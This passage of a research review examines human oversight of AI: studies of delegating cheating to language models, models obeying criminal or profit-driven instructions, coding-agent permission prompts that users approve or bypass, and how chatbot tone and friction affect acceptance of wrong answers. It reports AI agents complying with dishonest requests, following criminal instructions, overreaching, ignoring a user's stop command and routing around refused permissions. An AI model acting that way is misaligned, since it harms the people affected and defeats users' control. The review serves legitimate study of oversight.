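The instructions for chatbots were not detectably more dishonest than those for people. Study 4 tested this again with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. The 695 people in the analysis wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income on average and a machine 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and independent readers of the instructions did not notice it.

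The claim that people cheat more when they use AI is well supported only when AI use is compared with doing the task oneself. When people can word the request themselves, they seem to ask a machine for roughly what they would ask another person to do.

### How often agents obey

The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by reporting what the writer had wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, the human agents fully complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax game, human agents fully complied 26% of the time and the machine agent 61%. The agents did not know whether the writer had been addressing a person or a machine, and the die-roll result held when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave GPT-4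 those meant for people.

"Complied" here means cheating to the maximum, which obscures the fact that humans and the machine refused outright equally often in the tax game. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, both declared the whole income in 35% of cases. But humans often compromised by declaring part of it (39%), while the machine rarely did (4%), so the machine cheated much more than humans when it did not refuse.

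GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 also obeyed most requests for maximum cheating. Adding "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances" to the end of the user's instruction reduced compliance most, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that sentence. General reminders about honesty had much less effect on the three newer models.

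All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Later tests suggest that behaviour varies a lot with the model and the request. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits, and twelve of them followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted included GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the latter had obeyed 98% of the requests for maximum cheating on die rolls. A model that refuses to help cover up violent crime may still misreport a die roll for a few cents, so its behaviour on one kind of request is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

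Neither of these studies shows what a language model does with a vague goal when nobody asks for anything improper. The dial can't show this either, because it controlled a simple program that researchers had written to inflate the rolls. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) comes closer. Eric So had eight language models review company documents that contained ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, while the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the threshold for reporting to the regulator.

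Some system prompts included a paragraph that told the model its main objective was to "maximize" the company's profitability and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. With this paragraph, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 61% of cases, down from 74%. In So's follow-up with four models, which left out the warning, the profit goal still made dismissals 8.3 points more common. Goals of efficiency and growth had similar effects, but a safety goal had almost none.

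Again the models differed greatly. Two dismissed the risk over 15 points more often when given the profit goal, while three hardly changed, among them Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The cases were deliberately borderline, so a model that accepted the coordinator's view was not necessarily wrong or dishonest. But a manager who writes "maximize profitability" can apparently get a more convenient answer without asking for one. Köbis and colleagues worry about this outcome, which can happen even if the manager did not intend to cut corners.

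### Small stakes and real products

Cheating in the die-roll task earned people at most 25 cents, which came out of a research budget. Köbis and colleagues defend the task by citing studies in which it predicted fare dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. These studies are a good reason to think that the task measures something real about honesty, but a weaker reason to expect the dial to have the same effect on an actual tax return. More money would increase the temptation, but also the fear of being caught and perhaps the guilt.

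The victim in the tax game was the Red Cross, which participants cared about, rating their support for it at 5.7 out of 7 on average. But they gave their instructions in writing rather than with a dial, so the most dramatic result, 15% honesty, comes only from a game in which nobody in particular lost anything.

Some real products resemble the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing algorithm marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Department of Justice sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024 over alleged price-fixing. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of an Airbnb host who would never gather the neighbours to agree on higher prices but might happily use an algorithm that has the same effect.

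In the die-roll task, lying is the only way to earn more, so anyone who asks for profit is asking for lies. A landlord, however, can also raise profits without lying, by filling empty flats or cutting costs. Choosing "maximize profit" in a real product is therefore much weaker evidence of bad intent and much easier to excuse. Rahwan points out that no one can tell from a log showing the instruction "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently. Fewer people may knowingly ask for something dishonest in real products than in the die-roll task, but some may benefit from dishonesty they never thought about.

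For a chatbot or an agent that takes typed instructions, the 25% from Study 3 is probably a better guide than the dial's 85%. The dial result is more relevant when a company turns goals into ready-made buttons, presets or sliders, because the company then chooses the words.

People can also delegate by choosing among agents with different track records. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed people what human and machine agents had reported in the past. People preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Software companies might therefore lose some customers by making their agents more honest. In the interview, Köbis similarly argues that an AI that bends the rules to get results may outperform one that follows them.

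He proposes limits on instructions that state only a goal, especially in finance, healthcare and law enforcement. A product could ask how the user wants to reach the goal, or have them approve each questionable step, which would make them face the dishonest act again. Changing the labels is cheaper and needs no change to the model, but no company will label a setting "maximize cheating". A tax program could instead say that a setting "may understate your income". It is uncertain whether that would work, because Engelmann and colleagues' preview also showed people exactly what the program would do, and they cheated just as much.

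Köbis and colleagues also recommend always giving people the option to do the task themselves. After trying it both ways, 74% of participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would prefer to do similar tasks themselves in future. Study 2 suggests roughly how much the option could help. About half of the people offered the dial chose to report for themselves. If they were as honest as the group that had no machine, about 55% of all those offered the dial were honest, compared with 15% of those who had to use it. The option would help less with a product that people buy to avoid doing their own taxes.

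## Permission prompts for AI agents

AI agents that write software already ask people to approve individual steps, as Köbis and colleagues suggested, though mainly to prevent accidents. These permission prompts protect users only if users read them and understand what they are allowing. In a test with planted prompts, most people doing coding work approved a dangerous command. In a simulation of everyday tasks, people from outside the software industry refused unwanted actions much more often, probably more because of differences in the prompts than differences in the people.

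### Single actions and whole plans

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports that command-line users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week.

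Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users rejected 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. Changing direction is easy at that stage, and if the user's instruction was vague, the plan may be the first sign of how the agent has understood it. A permission prompt usually concerns one small step in a job the user has already agreed to.

People can reject a safe plan because they would like a different one, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans than in single prompts. To test that, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step into a plan and into a single prompt and count how many people refuse each.

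Many users also get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. For Kiro, the equivalent figure was 13.4%. Approval rates leave out the actions these users let through unseen, so the share of actions people allow is higher still.

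### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Approving 97% of prompts would be sensible if nearly all of them were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice a harmful one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

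The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about the prompts, and they may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them break anything. People working on their own company's code might be more careful. Anthropic describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous", so it is hard for others to judge how obvious the danger was.

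Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures when announcing a feature that makes most of these decisions for users, and poor decisions by users strengthen the case for that feature. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an automated check has since replaced most prompts by default, although users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

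Habituation, tiredness or a reasonable inference would each produce the fall from 17% to 5%. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, reading a thousand takes nearly three hours, and most people would want to find more than a handful of problems to justify that time. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people likewise checked more when it seemed worth the effort.

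These explanations call for different remedies. Making risky prompts look different might counter habituation, and a break might help with tiredness. If people have correctly learned that prompts are nearly always harmless, the only lasting remedy may be to stop asking about harmless actions. The test doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the planted prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

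Fading attention during the session can only be part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software, or they may not have understood the command.

### Why an approval rate does not measure vigilance

The 97% approval rate doesn't measure how careless users are. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent shows 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions, and users refuse 30. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they refuse one or two of the ten and approve the rest. The other 28 or 29 refusals, about 95% of the total, are of safe actions.

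| Imaginary users | Dangerous actions refused, of 10 | Safe actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As alert as Anthropic's testers | 1.4 on average | 28.6 on average | 97% |
| Catch every danger but also refuse some safe actions | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Catch every danger and refuse nothing else | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two groups have identical approval rates, although one lets through nearly nine dangerous actions and the other none. The ideal users in the third row approve more than either group. The rise from 93% to 97% between March and August therefore doesn't show that Claude Code's users became more careless, since the agent may have started making better requests. Measuring how many dangerous actions people catch requires a test with actions already known to be dangerous.

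Refusing a safe action isn't necessarily a mistake either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People probably refuse permission prompts for similar reasons, to steer the agent as well as to prevent harm.

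### What experienced users do

Experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

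Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and start watching the work as a whole, ready to intervene. This seems plausible, and someone who follows the whole job may notice a problem that no single command would reveal. But interruptions could also rise without anyone watching more closely, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer redirect the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

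In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions show that people are paying attention to the work, but they are weak evidence that the same people would stop a dangerous command in time, since deleting a folder can take less than a second. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts an incident in which a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

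Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from having no such rule, but its later test with the planted command supports the argument, at least for the kind of prompt that coding agents show.

### Everyday tasks and rules written in advance

Yan also ran an experiment on people outside the software industry. The 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

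Participants used one of three designs. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged for human review, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

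| Design | People | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model selects actions for review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Rules written in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, even though deciding before the agent is waiting for an answer should protect people from careless clicking. The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those prompts. People who had to approve every action allowed only 40% of the same seven actions. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group were approved automatically by an "allow" rule.

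It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received no prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer the rest. But that can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect people's reasons.

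Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan put later recruits only in the rules group to make up its numbers. Among the people assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger (25 points), though only 16 of them had written rules. The difference between the rules and the model's selection is less certain, since it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

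Choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision. Every action the assistant attempted in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the tasks, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that every attempt would be overreach, and someone who might one day want an assistant to look up a bank payment has a good reason not to choose "never". The rules didn't save much time either. The rules group spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time spent writing the rules, compared with 142 for those who approved everything, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People felt about equally in control with all three designs.

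### Why the two experiments differ so much

Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they reviewed each action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two percentages measure different things, because overreach need not be harmful. People can refuse to buy an airport lounge pass because they don't want one, and they can welcome an action that nobody asked for. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The group blocked about 68% of the other overreach.

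The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. Anyone can understand what posting publicly that they are travelling means. A shell command can have equally serious consequences that are less obvious, and the reader has to work them out.

How often overreach occurs may matter as much. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so a person who caught one had good reason to look for more. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command, possibly after dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants were also only supervising, and they had just answered eight questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take without asking. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task, and nobody had drawn their attention to permissions.

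Eighteen prompts are less tiring than 50, but the number of prompts is not a fully convincing explanation, because the testers refused only about 17% even early in their sessions. The results also don't show that programmers are more careless than other people, because the two groups never saw the same prompts. An experiment could give both groups the same actions, describe them either as commands or in plain language, and vary how many were dangerous. Until someone runs it, the 59.6% is best read as what people can do when prompts are few, clear and often worth refusing.

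### Unclear prompts, time pressure and habit

Reports of real accidents suggest that reading a prompt carefully is sometimes not enough to prevent them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files, such as by deleting documents or leaking passwords. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to decide. Some incidents involved both.

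In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command. Short prompts can be just as uninformative. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show.

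These reports don't show how often prompts fail, because people tend to report disasters and not the thousands of sessions in which nothing happened. In addition, 83 of the reports describe weaknesses that were not shown to have hurt anyone. The user's review was rarely the only cause. Mistakes by the model were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software were in 218.

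In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned time pressure. One said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything. A third worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and "after that, I stopped caring". This could reflect habituation or a sensible judgement that the requests were harmless.

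The 48% who say they read carefully may be overestimating themselves, since few of Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. However, the testers were a different group of people, and they may have read the command without understanding it. In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people reliably paid more attention to riskier requests, the testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command, but most of them missed it.

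Being careful about an agent's code doesn't seem to make people careful about its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards is no substitute for reading the permission prompt, because a command that deletes a file or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

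Developers who knew about accidents weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness. People who let agents act with little review may run into more trouble and hear about more of it, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that "horror stories" had made them more cautious, but the survey gives little reason to expect that publicising accidents will fix the problem.

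Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including running destructive commands and reading passwords. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though people who are already careful may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

### Asking about effects instead of commands

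Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that they tended towards two extremes. Either the user answers frequent prompts, or a model makes the decisions and the user has little insight into or control over them. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give approval in advance.

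Zhong and colleagues built a file system (the part of a computer that stores and organises files) that changes when permission prompts appear and what they contain. The agent works freely, but its changes stay provisional until the user reviews them at the end. The system interrupts the user only when a command touches something their rules don't yet cover. Suppose a routine-looking command secretly tries to copy the key that gives access to the user's servers. An ordinary prompt would show the routine-looking command. With the new system, the user instead decides whether the program may read the key, which people are much more likely to judge correctly.

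On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before while users had to respond less. Reviewing changes afterwards works only for what can be undone, so the system still has to ask before a program reads a secret. The tests don't show that people would read the final list of changes carefully. People may give a list of 200 changed files at the end of the day no more attention than they gave the prompts it replaced.

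A refusal can be unclear too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected what they had meant by refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they object only to the command, and are happy for the agent to find another way, or object to what the agent is trying to do.

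Software could also learn from people's answers. Yan suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule allowing messages to that person only. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline and should not count as a preference. Both can be right if the user has to confirm the rule, as Yan intends. But the confirmation is another prompt, and carelessly approving a rule would do more harm than carelessly approving a single message. It would help to word the confirmation more like a plan, with examples of what the rule would allow, and to show it rarely enough that people don't get used to it.

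## Conversational tone, added effort and the acceptance of wrong answers

A chatbot's wrong answer can do harm without a permission prompt, because the user only has to believe it. In an experiment with a health chatbot, people found false claims more credible when the chatbot was chattier, and they became more sceptical only if they checked the claims. Designers have tried to make people check, or at least think, by having them wait, answer a question or write their own answer first. The results are mixed, and the amount of effort seems to matter less than whether people use it to judge the chatbot's answer.

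### A chatty health assistant

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 American adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question from a list of samples, and its reply contained false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

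Some people got a highly conversational version of the assistant and others a plainer one. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the conversational version greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. Otherwise both versions followed the same prepared dialogue.

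Liao and Sundar also varied how people could check the information:

- One group had no way to check it.
- A second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. (Век instead describes a check button that didn't work.)
- A third had to click a check button before going on.
- A fourth could click the button or skip it.

People trusted the conversational version more and found its false information more credible. The icon made almost no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. McVerry reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether the conversational version misled many more people or only a few more.

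The group that had to click provides better evidence that checking causes doubt, because people who click an optional button may already be suspicious. The result is still hardly surprising, since the button let people check whether evidence supported the assistant's answer, and Liao and Sundar tested it only on false information. A good check should also make people more confident in correct answers, and this experiment couldn't show whether the button did that or just made people doubt everything.

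The participants rated how credible an answer was but did not have to act on it. But people often do act on chatbots' advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial of 6,474 participants, up to 79% of whom followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. For high-stakes recommendations, the figure was still above 60%. Following advice isn't necessarily a mistake, but these figures suggest that changing how credible a chatbot seems could have practical consequences.

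### What the tone changed

Liao and Sundar explain the effect by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. The conversational version weakened this belief, and the weaker belief was associated with greater trust. According to Век, the chatty style did not make people think the assistant more accurate or objective, so it seems only to have removed a reason for doubt.

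That doubt was a poor guide to whether the claims were true, since a machine's ability to detect emotions has nothing to do with whether ginger cures cancer. But a vague suspicion can protect people by leading them to reject a false claim they don't know how to assess.

Checking apparently affected different beliefs. In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar report that people who used the button relied less on the beliefs that machines are accurate and objective and that AI is magical. A check button may therefore lower trust in a chatty assistant without restoring the doubt that the chatty tone removed. If so, the same person could be just as easy to persuade next time, without the button.

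The conference abstract also attributes the effect of tone to social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody. The two explanations overlap, because an assistant that feels like somebody presumably feels less like a machine. But Liao and Sundar controlled only the tone and measured the beliefs, so their experiment is better evidence that tone affected trust than of why it did. The experiment also can't separate the influence of the small talk from that of the memory or the typing effect. This matters to a company, which could easily drop the small talk but would be reluctant to give up memory.

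### Who presses the button

According to Век, 61 of the 122 people with an optional button clicked it. The effort of a single click can hardly explain why the other half didn't. Perhaps they saw nothing that needed checking, or didn't care about the answer to a question they had picked from a list.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm chatbot led people to agree more with its wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some people always used the tools and others never did. If checking is mostly a personal habit, an optional fact-checking button would mostly help people who were going to check anyway. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although such people may be more careful in other ways too.

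*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) distinguishes features that make checking possible, such as source links, from features that build it into the interaction. Liao and Sundar's required button is the second kind. People may come to depend on such features. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites a month-long study in which people checked news stories by discussing them with a persuasive AI. Their accuracy rose while they had the AI, but four weeks later, without it, they did worse than at the start. Only 67 people completed the study, so the decline may not be typical, but a tool can check things for people without teaching them to do it themselves.

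### Admitted doubt and visible thinking

A chatbot that expresses doubt can also prompt people to check its answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". The effect depended on how the chatbot phrased its uncertainty.

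A phrase like this is most useful if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. If a developer told a model to begin every reply with "I'm not sure", the phrase wouldn't help users decide which replies to check, and they might ignore it, as Liao and Sundar's participants seem to have ignored the icon.

In another experiment that Welzel and Vincent describe, Kim and colleagues compared the effects of explanations and clickable sources. Explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones, probably because readers can compare the answer with something outside it. This protection fails if the chatbot has invented the source and the reader doesn't open the link.

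Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they reply. In January 2026, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues tested how this affects people who want help with a personal problem (*Watching AI Think*). Participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a difficult feeling. For one group, a panel displayed a thought about emotional support for five seconds before each suggestion. A second group saw a thought about expertise, and a third saw none. The chatbot was prompted to produce suggestions in the same way for all three groups.

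People described the chatbot with emotional thoughts as warm and caring, and the one with expert thoughts as trustworthy and competent. They found the chatbot with no visible thoughts less warm and less interested in them. Yet the thoughts contained no reasoning that anyone could check. In a typical one, the chatbot stated that it aimed to give expert guidance based on evidence. Stating this aim made the chatbot seem competent, much as a label can change how people see a product.

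Cox and colleagues did not test whether people accepted bad advice. The closest evidence comes from a loan-approval experiment they cite, in which He and colleagues found that conversational explanations increased people's understanding and trust but also their overreliance. In another study they cite, by Pang and colleagues, letting people inspect and edit a model's chain of reasoning made them more aware of its assumptions but also more confident, so inspecting and editing the reasoning does not guarantee caution either.

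### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied it to advice from AI. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

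These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The three designs may also work for different reasons. Someone who has already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's, while someone who has only waited may not have thought about the question.

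Later experiments have not always reproduced the benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one in which 373 people received AI recommendations while judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing all failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, especially among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

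The difficulty of checking might also explain this failure. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, explanations helped only when checking was easier than solving the maze. A person can trace a proposed route and see that it runs into a wall, but can't look at a patient's file and see whether the patient will be violent next year. Making people think for longer may therefore only give them more time to agree with the AI.

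Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another result that supports the same conclusion. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but they relied on them least when they saw the complete solution. If effort were valuable for its own sake, the partial solution should have worked better than the complete one, because it left people with more to work out.

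### The right question about a plan

AI systems increasingly produce a plan before they start work, as Claude Code does, and a plan can be as persuasive as an answer. In January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on such plans. They gave 214 people writing tasks and an AI that produced both a plan and a draft. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. The first looked for the plan's assumptions, the second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third did both. A control group answered no questions. Everyone then judged whether the draft was ready to use.

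Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental workload. Doing both exercises brought no extra benefit and may have done harm, so forcing people to think more was not enough to make them more careful.

A made-up example suggests why the questions might differ. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of customer complaints, and the AI plans to rank them by how often they occur. Someone looking for assumptions may notice that the plan treats common complaints as the most important, even though one customer has reported an electric shock. Someone who instead imagines ranking the complaints by date is thinking about a plan nobody has proposed, and could easily miss the problem.

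In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people's thinking style and familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgements, but overreliance depended mainly on the questions. Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, found that personal characteristics determined who checked. The two results are compatible because Yazan and colleagues let users decide whether to check, while Ghosh and colleagues' interface made most people stop and answer something.

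### Friction at every turn

Chatbots could also demand effort each time the user sends a message. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (August 2026) built six versions of this idea on GPT-4o and compared them with an ordinary chatbot. Twenty-four people used the chatbots for short writing tasks.

| Design | What it did |
|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Required a prompt of at least 20 words and kept the reply to about half the prompt's length |
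| User Echo | Made users draft their own answer before the model replied |
| Hold Reveal | Blurred the reply unless users held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time |
| Less is More | Limited each reply to one sentence |
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions |

All six designs made the work harder and slower than the ordinary chatbot did, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. The effects on what people remembered were less consistent. Chen and Gero conclude that friction supported people's involvement when it kept them forming or interpreting ideas, and hindered it when they had to spend their effort satisfying a rule or managing the interface.

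The rise in ownership is surprising because holding down four keys adds nothing to an essay. People may feel that a text is theirs partly because it was inconvenient to produce. Ownership is therefore an unreliable sign that someone has checked the content, and it might even make them slower to admit that a sentence is wrong. Chen and Gero studied involvement in writing, and their main measures did not include whether people accepted the model's mistakes.

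### Thinking or just waiting

If delay gives people time to form their own view, a forced wait might work as well as a forced answer. In October 2026, Su, Rimell and colleagues tried to separate the effects of waiting and answering in *Who Thinks First?*, a study of 398 people who wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week using summaries of four sources.

| Group | People | Help while writing |
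|---|---|---|
| No AI | 99 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 98 | An ordinary chatbot from the start |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 107 | A tutoring chatbot at first, with the ordinary one available once the essay had a position and a supporting claim |
| Time-matched | 94 | The same tutoring chatbot at first, with the ordinary one available after the delay that someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group had experienced |

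Afterwards, without AI help, everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support.

People in the Engage-to-Unlock group spent longer writing and reported more effort than people who had the standard chatbot. They then judged the passages faster, so the total time did not differ significantly. They also sent the chatbot more prompts, which suggests that the friction did not discourage them from using it.

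People who had to develop an argument sent more prompts and judged the passages faster than the time-matched group, who only had to wait. They were also better at identifying what kind of error a passage contained, but only about as accurate at spotting errors. For anyone worried that people accept wrong answers, the similar accuracy matters more than the gain in speed.

The time-matched group is also a flawed control. Su and colleagues randomly assigned people to the first three groups but recruited the time-matched group later, so the people in it may have differed from the others. Both groups saw a ring that filled up as the ordinary chatbot came closer to being available, but in the time-matched group the ring replayed somebody else's progress. A ring that moves regardless of what a person writes could be confusing or discouraging, and some of the difference might come from that rather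 than from the wait itself.

The experiment also tested a carry-over effect, since participants looked for planted errors after they had finished using the chatbot. By then they knew the sources well and had been asked to judge each passage. They might be less alert to a mistake the chatbot introduces into their own essay.

### A warning about this reply

In an August 2026 experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warnings that people only had to read with warnings they had to answer. In the preregistered study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate participants at certain points, for instance by flattering them, favouring a brand or adding something they hadn't asked for. A separate AI monitored the conversation and spoke to the user through an animated dog.

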